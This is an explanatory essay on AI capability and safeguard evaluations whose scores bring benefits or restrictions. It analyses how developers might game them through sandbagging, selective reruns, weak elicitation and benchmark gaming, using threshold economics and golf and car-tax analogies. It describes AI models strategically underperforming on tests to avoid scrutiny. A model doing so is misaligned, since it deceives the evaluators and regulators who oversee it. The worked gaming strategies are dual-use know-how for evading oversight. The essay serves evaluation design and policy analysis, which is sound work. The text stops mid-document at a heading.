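# AI evaluations that grant privileges or trigger restrictions, and how developers game them

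## What AI evaluations measure and what can depend on the result

AI evaluations are tests that developers, governments and independent organisations run to learn what AI models can do and how they behave. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. Whether the model would try this unprompted is a question of tendency, which needs a different kind of test.

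A model's evaluation score can now affect its developer. A high score may help the developer win a government contract, early access or faster approval. On a test of dangerous capabilities, though, a high score may mean the developer has to add protections, hold back a release or accept closer supervision. Developers have the most at stake in the results and also considerable influence over them, because they run many of the tests themselves and supply the model for the rest.

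### A test of hacking skill

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its basic test comes from capture the flag, a game that security professionals play. The organisers hide a "flag", typically a short string of text, in a computer system, and the player has to find and exploit a weakness in the system to retrieve the flag. AISI's suite has 71 such tasks, which cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking codes and reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

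A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, evaluators wrap it in software called a scaffold, which passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and lets the model decide what to try next. Each model gets five runs at each task, each capped at 50 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. A run succeeds only if the model captures the flag, and the score is the share of runs that succeed. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of these tasks.

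Carrying out an attack takes more than solving isolated puzzles, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model gets the tools in Kali Linux, a standard hacking toolkit, and earns partial credit for the steps it completes. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. However, the network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

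By December the institute was testing stronger models on harder networks. Two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That network had tighter security and no deliberately planted way in.

### Elicitation

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from 2024, lists the usual methods. Testers reword the instructions, adjust settings such as the randomness of the model's answers, give the model extra training on the kind of task being tested, get around its safeguards, or build it a better scaffold. The same model can score very differently depending on how much effort testers put into elicitation.

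The token budget is the simplest example of how a tester's choices affect a score. Let *S*(*t*) be the share of runs in which the model has captured the flag by the time it has spent *t* tokens. *S*(*t*) never falls as *t* grows, and a published score is its value at the budget the tester chose. If *S*(*t*) is still rising at that budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The token budget has a large effect on measured capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports this effect as a change in *time horizon*, defined here as the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. About 8% of the tasks in the hacking suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no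 model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. A tight cap affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly with the time a person would need. Long tasks are also usually the ones a worried regulator cares about.

The size of this effect varies too much from test to test to allow a simple correction. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from the usual budget to a much larger one added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, but only about 0.3 points on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro. Letting a model submit more than one answer on Humanity's Last Exam raised its score to 1.7 times what the first submission earned. They also reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results, many of them developers' own announcements. Of these, 69% gave no token budget and 77% gave no time limit, so outsiders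 can't tell how much effort went into getting those scores.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts and scaffold on the same tasks they later score. AISI keeps one set of tasks for tuning and another for testing, which is standard practice in machine learning.

### Testing the safeguards

A *safeguard* is a measure that limits the harm a capable model can do. A developer might filter the model's answers, close the accounts of suspicious users, or train the model to refuse certain requests. In a safeguard test, evaluators try to get harmful help from the product despite its safeguards.

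Under AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer first states a requirement, such as stopping users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks, and says which attackers it has in mind. It then lists its safeguards and gathers evidence that they work. Much of that evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards, and AISI wants outsiders either to do some of this testing or to check the results. Because people keep finding new ways around safeguards, the developer also needs a plan for retesting them. Finally, it must use all of this to argue that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so.

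Safeguards make capability tests harder to interpret, because a model that refuses to hack and a model that can't hack both score zero. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test-run records that found quality problems including refusals and faulty tool use. To avoid refusals, evaluators ask for safeguards to be turned off. The December result came from models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI warned that it does not describe performance where safeguards are engaged, as in public use.

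So a model with an alarming capability score can still be an acceptable product if its safeguards hold. A developer can also, accidentally or deliberately, present a model's refusals as evidence that it lacks the skill.

### Who knows what

Four parties matter: the developer that builds the model, the outside evaluator that tests it, the regulator that attaches consequences to the result, and the buyer that wants to use the model.

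The developer knows the most about its model, including what went into the training data, how the model did on internal tests and which techniques bring out its best work. The access that AISI wants from developers is a fair guide to what outsiders lack. It includes a "helpful only" version of the model (one not trained to refuse), the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and conversations with the staff who have tested it most. Outsiders also need time and the current version of the model. After its April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model) of Mythos Preview. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier one, and solved a second network that the earlier one had failed to solve. Anyone relying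 on the April figures would have had accurate results for a version that the developer had already improved.

An outside evaluator can know details of its tests that developers don't. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains that the institute keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare their unreleased models under the same conditions, which none of the developers can do. SecureBio, a private organisation that works on biological risk, controls its analysis and write-up, but it shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information for removal. Even a careful public report may therefore omit information that the developer and the evaluator both know.

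A regulator may have secret intelligence about who would misuse a model and how, and it may prefer not to publish the threshold it plans to use. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that a US government framework for testing advanced models would not disclose its criteria or the participating companies.

The buyer, say a bank or a ministry, knows the job it wants done, the state of its data and the weak spots in its systems. It knows only what others publish about the model and what it can learn from a trial. These roles can overlap. A government may test, regulate and buy the same model through three offices that don't necessarily talk to each other.

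### Thresholds

A *threshold* is a test result at which a stated consequence begins, such as completing 60 of 100 tasks. Reaching a *privilege threshold* gives the developer a benefit, while reaching a *restriction threshold* puts a burden or limit on the developer. The *direction of the incentive* is whether the developer gains from a higher or lower measured score.

The thresholds that AISI discussed in 2024 were the kind that trigger restrictions. Each was a testable capability that indicates severe risk and should prompt steps to reduce it. The institute hoped to decide in advance which test results would show that a threshold had been crossed. This is difficult because changing the token budget alone can move a score considerably.

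### Deliberate distortion and honest error

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. The developer may arrange it, or the model may do it on its own. *AI Sandbagging*, a paper from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, calls it "strategic underperformance" and shows in experiments that models can do it when instructed. For example, a developer could find out which chemistry questions a regulator will use and train its model to get them wrong.

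Weak elicitation can produce the same low score as deliberate sandbagging. AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task in its long-run comparisons. It says this understates what they can do, but keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over time. One developer might choose the same cap to save money, while another might choose it because its private runs at 50 million tokens exceeded a restriction threshold. They would submit identical results, although only the second developer is sandbagging.

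*Overclaiming* is reporting more ability or safety than the evidence supports. A developer that runs a test ten times, averages 65% and announces only the run that reached 80% is overclaiming. Scores also vary by chance, so a lucky result can mislead even a developer that reports every result. If a model has a 50% chance of finishing The Last Ones on each attempt, it has about a 17% chance of finishing three or fewer of ten attempts, and about a 38% chance of finishing six or more. Small samples are common among the hardest tasks, which take the longest to build and run. Only six tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite would take an expert eight hours or more.

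*Benchmark gaming* is raising a test score without a matching improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, a developer might train its model on near-copies of the questions in a well-known programming test. The model's score would jump, but customers would find it no better at fixing their software.

An outdated test can give a similar picture even when nobody is gaming it. Questions that have been on the web for years get into training data by accident, and scores gradually rise. A test can also become too easy, so that two models scoring close to 100% may differ a great deal in ability. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI concluded that the suite was near the limit of what it could measure.

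### One model, two thresholds

Suppose a developer, Harrow Labs, tests its new model on 100 hacking tasks, and the threshold is 60 tasks solved. If the model has a 58% chance of solving each task, it has about a 38% chance of reaching the threshold by luck in a single run.

In the first case, reaching 60 wins a contract to search government software for security holes. Harrow's managers have a strong reason to pay for a larger token budget and a better scaffold, which is legitimate if the customer will use the model in the same way. They also have a reason to try again after a 57. If they run the test three times and report the best result, their chance of reporting a score of at least 60 rises to about three in four. Training the model on tasks that resemble the test's would raise that chance further.

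In the second case, reaching 60 delays the release by three months while a regulator inspects the safeguards. The model and tasks are the same, but the small token budget now seems adequate to the team, and they tell the engineer who wants another week to improve the scaffold that there isn't time. If the first run scores 62, someone suggests that the tools were probably misconfigured and the team should run it again. With up to three tries, Harrow's chance of getting at least one score below 60 is well over 90%.

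In either case, Harrow can stop testing when it gets a score that suits it, without faking any results. The regulator or the buyer sees one plausible score. How much does what developers hide, exaggerate or train for depend on whether the score brings a reward or a restriction? And can anyone design a threshold at which Harrow does best by reporting its honest score of 58?

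## Privilege or restriction, and whether a high or a low score pays

Two things change between Harrow's first case and its second. The consequence goes from a benefit (the contract) to a burden (the delay), and the score that suits Harrow goes from high to low. It's easy to treat these as one change and conclude that rewards make developers exaggerate while restrictions make them hide ability. But either can change without the other, which gives four combinations:

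| | A higher score is better for the developer | A lower score is better for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **The consequence is a benefit** | A contract for a model that solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks | Permission to release a model that solves fewer than 60 |
| **The consequence is a burden** | A duty to pay a doctor to check every answer, if a medical model scores under 90% on a diagnosis test | A three-month delay for a model that solves at least 60 |

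Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low, is usually discussed in cases like the delay. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of ways in which models might act strategically, cites the EU AI Act as an example of a law that applies extra scrutiny to highly capable models. The paper is about models that hide their abilities to avoid that scrutiny, but developers have the same motive.

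### A permission earned by failing a test

The release permission is a privilege, but a developer gets it when its model scores low on a test of dangerous capabilities. The permission therefore rewards sandbagging, just as the delay does.

In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, which are open-weight, so anyone can download them and train them further. OpenAI's internal rules, its Preparedness Framework, define a "High" level of dangerous capability. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model in its ordinary form fell short of High in all three categories the company tracks: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

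In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could train gpt-oss up to High. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with a web browser to help, and separately on capture-the-flag challenges. The trained model still did worse than o3, another OpenAI model that was itself below High. They write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

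So a low score helped OpenAI get a permission it wanted, and OpenAI ran the tests itself. That doesn't mean it sandbagged. It put far more work into elicitation than a company looking for a low score would choose to. Outsiders can also download the weights and repeat the training, so OpenAI had some reason to expect that a half-hearted effort would be discovered. A less scrupulous developer with a closed model could get a similar permission by putting less effort into elicitation.

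Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this kind of reasoning an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe to deploy because it can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. They wrote that developers at the time mostly relied on such arguments, explicitly or implicitly. One weakness they list is that evaluators under commercial pressure to deploy may pick tasks that the model does badly on.

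### Golf handicaps

Golf handicaps also give players a benefit, but worse play earns a larger one. A golfer's Handicap Index is roughly how many strokes over a course's standard the golfer takes when playing well, so better players have lower indexes. In a handicap competition, players subtract strokes from their scores according to their index so that weak and strong players can compete. Someone with an honest index of 10 who raises it to 15 gets to subtract about five extra strokes. Golfers call this sandbagging, and AI researchers use the same word.

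Suppose the same golfer wants to play in the US Open. An amateur needed an index of 0.4 or lower to enter in 2026, according to the United States Golf Association's *15 Champions Among 10,201 Entries for 126th U.S. Open at Shinnecock Hills* (2026). The golfer now wants to look as strong as possible. Free strokes and a place in the championship are both benefits, so the difference between benefits and burdens can't explain why a player would push the index up for one and down for the other.

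Golfers distort their handicap index in both directions. In *Vanity Handicaps*, a *Golf Digest* advice column, Knuth (2009) estimated that about 9% of players have an index lower than it should be. These players give up free strokes to look good, and the reader who wrote in complained that this was ruining the club's matches.

### A licence or a lifted ban

Whether something counts as a benefit can also depend on how people describe it. The MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Senate, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Suppose a regulator with this power approves only models that solve fewer than 60 of the 100 hacking tasks. A supporter might call this a licence for models that score below 60, which sounds like a benefit, while an opponent might call it a ban that stays in force for models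 that score 60 or above, which sounds like a burden. Either way, Harrow can release its model if it scores 57 but not if it scores 62.

Whether the rule is a benefit or a burden depends on what Harrow could have done otherwise, and people can disagree about which alternative to compare it with. To find the direction of the incentive, we only need to know whether Harrow would rather score 57 or 62.

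### When manipulation pays

A simple model shows when a developer gains by manipulating its score. Let *d* be the number of points between the developer's honest score and the nearest score on the favourable side of the threshold. Let *B* be the value of being on that side, *c* the cost of moving the score by one point, *p* the chance that someone detects the manipulation, and *F* the penalty if they do. Manipulation pays when

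*B* > *c*·*d* + *p*·*F*

Suppose that *B* is $50 million, *c* is $5 million, *p* is 0.2 and *F* is $100 million. The expected penalty is then $20 million, which leaves $30 million to spend on moving the score. At $5 million a point, manipulation pays if the developer is less than 6 points from the threshold, or less than 30 points if moving the score costs only $1 million a point.

These figures assume that a developer that gets caught pays the penalty but keeps the benefit. If it loses the benefit too, the expected benefit falls from *B* to (1 − *p*)·*B*, or $40 million, and the two distances fall to 4 points and 20 points. If it keeps the benefit, an expected penalty of $50 million would stop manipulation at any distance, however little it costs to move the score. An expected penalty that large would require a 50% chance of detection at the same penalty, or a $250 million penalty at the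 same chance of detection.

Whether a developer benefits from a high or a low score affects *c*, because lowering a score is usually easier than raising it. The formula has no separate term for direction, since *d* is just a distance.

The model also assumes that developers will cheat whenever it benefits them, but evidence from golf suggests that many people won't. For *Sandbagging*, Sachau, Simmering and colleagues (2014) surveyed over 2,400 recreational golfers. The vast majority said they wouldn't inflate their handicap even where the practice was common and they could get away with it. That is easy to say in a survey, so the true number of sandbaggers may be higher. Golfers who were willing to do it were also more likely to believe that others did. If developers are similar, suspecting a rival of cheating could make a developer readier to cheat.

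### Notches and bunching

A *notch* is a jump in payoff at a threshold. If a score of 60 wins the contract, Harrow gains nothing by going from 58 to 59, $50 million by going from 59 to 60, and nothing more by going from 60 to 61. Economists distinguish a notch from a *kink*, where the payoff changes slope without jumping. A contract that paid $1 million a point up to 60 and $2 million a point above it would have a kink at 60.

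*Bunching* is an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a notch. Economists first used it to study taxes, and Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, describes its spread to other fields. The inequality predicts where bunching should occur. If *c* is $5 million and a score of 60 wins a contract, developers with honest scores of 55 to 59 will raise them to 60, leaving a gap at 55 to 59 and a spike at 60 in the chart of reported scores. If a score of 60 instead triggers a delay, developers with honest scores of 60 to 64 will lower them to 59, so the position of the spike shows whether a high or a low score benefits developers.

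The US Gas Guzzler Tax provides unusually clear evidence of this. It rises in steps as fuel economy falls, so a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500 and one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) looked at the taxed models from 1991 to 2009, when every step fell between a rating ending in .4 and one ending in .5. They found 150 models just above a step, where the tax is lower, and 99 just below one. If the two endings were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. Light trucks, which are exempt, and cars too efficient to owe the tax showed no such pattern, so a quirk of engineering is an unlikely explanation.

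The bunching was strongest at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax falls to zero. Sallee and Slemrod predicted from the rest of the distribution that 57% of the cars within one mile per gallon of that line would be above it, but 82% were. They suggest that automakers may also have wanted to avoid the stigma of the "gas guzzler" label, which would make *B* larger than the tax saving.

Automakers were also more likely to improve models that were close to a threshold. In March 2007, Canada unexpectedly introduced taxes on inefficient vehicles and rebates for efficient ones. Among models within 0.3 litres per 100 kilometres of a better bracket, about 28% improved by at least that much in the next model year, compared with 13.5% of other models.

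Cars with higher sales were more likely to be on the cheaper side of a step. That makes sense if redesigning a car has a fixed cost, because the total tax saving grows with every car sold. Manipulating an AI test probably has a fixed cost too. Once a developer has built a way to do it, moving the score a few more points may take little extra work, so the inequality would be more realistic with a fixed cost added to *c*·*d*.

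Notches also create uneven incentives. A developer scoring 58 has a strong reason to gain two points, while one scoring 40 may have no reason to improve. The published version of the paper, *Car Notches* (2012), concludes that notches are an inefficient substitute for smooth policies because the incentive varies so much between decision-makers.

It would be hard to detect gaming by AI developers from scores bunched just on the favorable side of a threshold. Sallee and Slemrod had 1,221 taxed car models, all rated on the same scale. There are far fewer advanced AI models, and developers test them with different tasks and token budgets. Luck alone typically moves a score on 100 tasks by about 5 points, which would blur any spike. A lack of visible bunching would therefore be weak evidence that developers are honest.

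### The argument that only the direction matters

If a licence and a lifted ban create the same incentives, perhaps the difference between privileges and restrictions doesn't matter at all. The argument goes like this:

1. A developer compares what it gets on one side of the threshold with what it gets on the other, and doesn't care what anyone calls the difference.
2. A $50 million benefit on one side and a $50 million burden on the other make the same difference, so *B* is $50 million in both cases.
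3. The cost of moving the score, the chance of detection and the penalty depend on how far the score has to move and in which direction. They don't depend on whether the threshold brings a benefit or a burden.
4. The developer manipulates its score whenever *B* > *c*·*d* + *p*·*F*.

It follows that two thresholds with the same stakes and the same favourable side invite the same manipulation, whatever their labels.

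The Canadian scheme comes close to testing this, because it put taxes and rebates on a single scale that always rewarded lower fuel consumption. Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the 2007 and 2008 model years. Of the 46 whose tax or rebate status changed, 41 moved to a better bracket and 5 to a worse one. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that a dollar of rebate had the same effect as a dollar of tax, because 129 of the 146 matched models that the scheme affected in 2007 owed the tax, and the analysis combined them with the models that received rebates.

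The argument is valid, but its premises may not be true. Managers may care about the label if they work harder to avoid a loss than to win an equal gain, as experiments on framing have tried to show. Benefits and burdens also tend to come from different people. A customer who awards a contract will use the model and may notice that it's worse than its score suggested, but a regulator who clears a model because of a low score may never see its full capabilities. In practice, then, the chance of detecting a falsely high score could be quite different from the chance of detecting a falsely low one.

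### Who takes the test, and who has to prove what

The inequality assumes that the developer is already taking the test. Whether a developer takes it at all depends heavily on whether the consequence is a benefit or a burden.

A delay for high scores and a permission for low scores both reward a low score, but only the permission gives a developer a reason to take a voluntary test. Suppose that the test costs Harrow $5 million and that Harrow still has a 38% chance of scoring at least 60. If a score of at least 60 wins a $50 million contract, an honest attempt is worth $19 million on average, so Harrow takes the test. If that score instead brings a delay that costs $50 million, Harrow would pay $5 million for the test, lose another $19 million on average and get nothing in return, so it skips the test. If a score below 60 wins a permission worth $50 million, Harrow's 62% chance of getting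 it is worth $31 million, so it takes the test and has a reason to score low.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations to argue that audits should be mandatory and independent. They said voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. The letter is lobbying and offers no data on which companies decline tests. But incentives support its argument for tests that can only hurt the developer, since a developer gains nothing by volunteering for them.

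Even a mandatory scheme needs a default rule for untested models. If developers may sell them, Harrow can avoid a restriction by testing late or not at all. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, an untested model stays off the market, so Harrow loses sales every week it delays the test.

Developers may also try to avoid the test by falling outside the group that must take it. The US Open's 0.4 handicap limit applies only to amateurs, since professionals can enter without a handicap. Sallee and Slemrod recount that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with windows and upholstered back seats. An AI developer could similarly argue that the law doesn't cover its kind of model.

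The default applies when there's no evidence, but when the evidence is weak, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law restricts models whose true success rate is 60% or more, and requires proof at the common 5% significance level. On a 100-task test, a regulator that has to prove a model is over the line needs a score of at least 69. A developer that has to prove its model is under the line needs a score of 51 or less. A score from 52 to 68 proves neither, so the model is restricted if the burden is on the developer and unrestricted if it is on the regulator.

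Harrow's score of 58 is in that range. If the regulator has the burden of proof, Harrow can release its model without manipulating anything. If Harrow has the burden, its honest score is 7 points too high, and lowering it through manipulation is worth the money if each point costs $1 million, but not if each costs $5 million. Putting the burden on developers keeps more doubtful models off the market, but it gives a developer whose model really is under the line a new reason to cheat.

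A safety case can make that cheating harder. This is the developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives an illustrative sketch in which the developer lists capability "red lines" and provides evidence that its model doesn't cross them. Goemans and colleagues would also have the developer show that its elicitation was thorough and let independent reviewers read the records of the runs. Under such a rule, Harrow couldn't rely on a low score from a small token budget. It would also have to fake the record of its elicitation work, which raises *c*.

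### Changing the product or only the score

A score can also change because the product has changed, which may be what the policymaker wanted. Automakers can get past a tax notch with lighter parts, low-friction lubricants or small changes to the bodywork, which actually reduce the car's fuel use. Some changes are harder to classify. One device, popularly attributed to the tax, forces a manual gearbox to skip from first gear to fourth at certain speeds, and drivers can buy kits marketed as a way to disable it.

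New York's school exams show that scores can rise without students knowing any more. Teachers used to grade their own schools' Regents exams, which students must pass to graduate. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have been just below the pass marks in core subjects. Manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-scoring near misses, and disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

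Similarly, an AI developer whose model is over a hacking threshold can remove material on computer attacks from the training data or train the model to fail the regulator's questions. Both lower the score, but only the first makes the model worse at hacking and therefore less dangerous. A developer that wants a higher score can likewise improve the model or game the benchmark.

Whether it is cheaper to improve a model or fake its score may depend on how many points the developer needs. Suppose that a real improvement costs $7 million a point, with no risk of a penalty. If faking costs $5 million a point plus an expected penalty of $20 million, the real improvement is cheaper at every distance where either is worth doing. If faking costs $1 million a point plus the same expected penalty, the real improvement is cheaper only for gaps of up to 3 points. Harrow, two points short of the score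 it needs for its contract, would spend $14 million on a better model, because faking the score would cost $22 million. A rival ten points short would need $70 million to improve its model, which is more than the contract is worth, but could fake the score for $30 million.

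## AI programmes of 2026 sorted by what a high score brings

Unlike Harrow's hacking test, some real programmes measure the security of a service or the computing power that went into a model, and several have no published pass mark. This table sorts seven programmes by which result suits the developer.

| Programme | Who tests | What they measure | What follows | Result that suits the developer | Status in December 2026 |
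|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing through USAi | CAISI, a US government testing centre | Models that federal agencies may adopt | Evidence for agencies choosing a model | High | In force |
| FedRAMP's priority route for AI | The supplier and an independent assessor | Security of an online AI service | Faster approval to sell to agencies | High | Open since August 2025 |
| State liability proposals | A licensed private body | How well the developer controls risks | Protection in lawsuits | High | Proposed |
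| EU regulatory sandboxes | The developer, under a national authority | Whether a system meets the EU AI Act | Guidance and quicker approval | High | In force, with sandboxes opening country by country |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | The developer | Computing power used in training | Extra safety duties | Low | In force |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Mostly the developer | Dangerous capabilities | Stronger safeguards or a delayed release | Low | In force as company policy |
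| MONITOR Act | A new federal regulator | Risks of an advanced model | Permission to release | Low for dangerous capabilities | Bill before the US Senate |

Developers whose models score high receive most of the benefits and bear both burdens. The MONITOR Act would give a benefit for a low score. None of the seven programmes places a burden on developers whose models score low.

### Purchasing, legal protection and faster compliance

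The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests models from several leading developers under voluntary agreements. In March 2026 it also agreed to support evaluations for USAi, according to Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, runs USAi as a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI models. The agreement has no known pass mark. If an agency compares Harrow's 58 with a rival's 61, Harrow would want a higher score, but how much higher depends on the rival.

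Suppliers of online software usually need security approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before federal agencies can use their services. In August 2025 FedRAMP began moving some AI services to the front of its queue, chiefly chatbots for everyday use by federal workers. A supplier has to show that its service is secure and that it keeps agencies' data separate. FedRAMP does not consider the model's hacking ability. Suppliers gain from a high result, so they are tempted to make their services look more secure than they are.

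Several state proposals would protect developers in court if an independent body had verified them. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, was an early example. The state would license private bodies to check developers' safety practices, and a certified developer could use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Developers seeking certification want high marks for safety and low marks for dangerous capabilities. The protection is worth most to the developer with the riskiest product, which expects the most lawsuits. If developers can choose and pay their verifiers, lenient verifiers will attract business more easily.

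In an EU regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under a national authority's supervision before selling it. The EU AI Act originally gave each member state until August 2026 to have one, and Spain opened its own early. After the sandbox, the company receives a report that other authorities must take into account, which can speed up approval. It is also exempt from fines under the Act if it followed the authority's guidance in good faith.

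However, a good report doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a product meets the rules until someone shows otherwise. To get that, a company must follow recognised technical standards instead. The sandbox therefore has no large notch like the one at Harrow's score of 60, so companies have less reason to game the result.

### Burdens on capable models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Researchers estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, while 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

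The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The capability evaluations therefore come after the model crosses the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

A developer can lower its count by training the model less, which usually makes the model less capable, or by finding a more efficient method, which may not. Training the model to fail questions doesn't lower the count. The count also leaves out the computing power users use to run the model, although AISI found that a larger token budget greatly increases what a model can do. To limit these gaps, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model above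 the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk.

Developers' own safety frameworks use capability evaluations. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI has placed two models at the Critical level for their hacking capabilities. The company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed them. The framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

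Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets each developer choose its own thresholds. A developer that fears a penalty could comply more strictly or write a vaguer framework that is harder to violate.

Under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, the decision would no longer be the company's. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. If the regulator judged the finished product, Harrow would want a low score on the hacking test and a high score on the safeguard test. A model that refuses every request to hack would get both, unless the regulator also tested it with the safeguards off.

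### Executive Order 14409

US Executive Order 14409 is harder to classify because the label it creates can both delay a model and give its developer a route to customers. Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models get the label. Developers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

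Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early.

A separate part of the order creates a possible sales channel. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help federal agencies and local governments get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Organisations that run critical infrastructure qualify too, among them utilities, small local banks and hospitals in rural areas. The order doesn't specify who would pay, so the label offers access to customers but doesn't guarantee sales.

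The section on advanced models ends with a statement that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft that allowed up to 90 days of government access. Trump called off the planned signing after technology leaders objected, and Tillipman writes that one concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The order Trump later signed kept that statement and cut the maximum access period to 30 days.

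The denial covers only that section of the order, and the government has other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for records about the framework. Because Anthropic couldn't quickly check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

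The government allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. It had imposed them because of a concern that officials later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), according to a letter from five senators that the Office of Sen. Mark Warner published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). So a developer can avoid a licence under the order and still have its product taken off the market because of a weakness in its safeguards.

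### Two kinds of early access

People use "early access" for both the government's access and the partners' access, but they have opposite effects on the developer.

Government access burdens the developer, which has to hand over a valuable unreleased model and may have to hold back its release for up to 30 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, suggests that developers consider whether to allow for this period in their release plans. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than that. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have a model to themselves.

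Partners benefit from access because they can use an advanced model to find holes in their own systems before attackers get the model. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The developer can also benefit if partners pay for access or become regular customers. Partners aren't chosen by a capability evaluation, and the selection criteria aren't public.

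A restriction can also leave a developer with only partners to sell to. In June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Two weeks earlier, they and many others had been able to use it. On the same day as the restoration, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners at the government's request. For both companies, partner access was better than no sales and worse than an ordinary release.

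### When a developer wants the label

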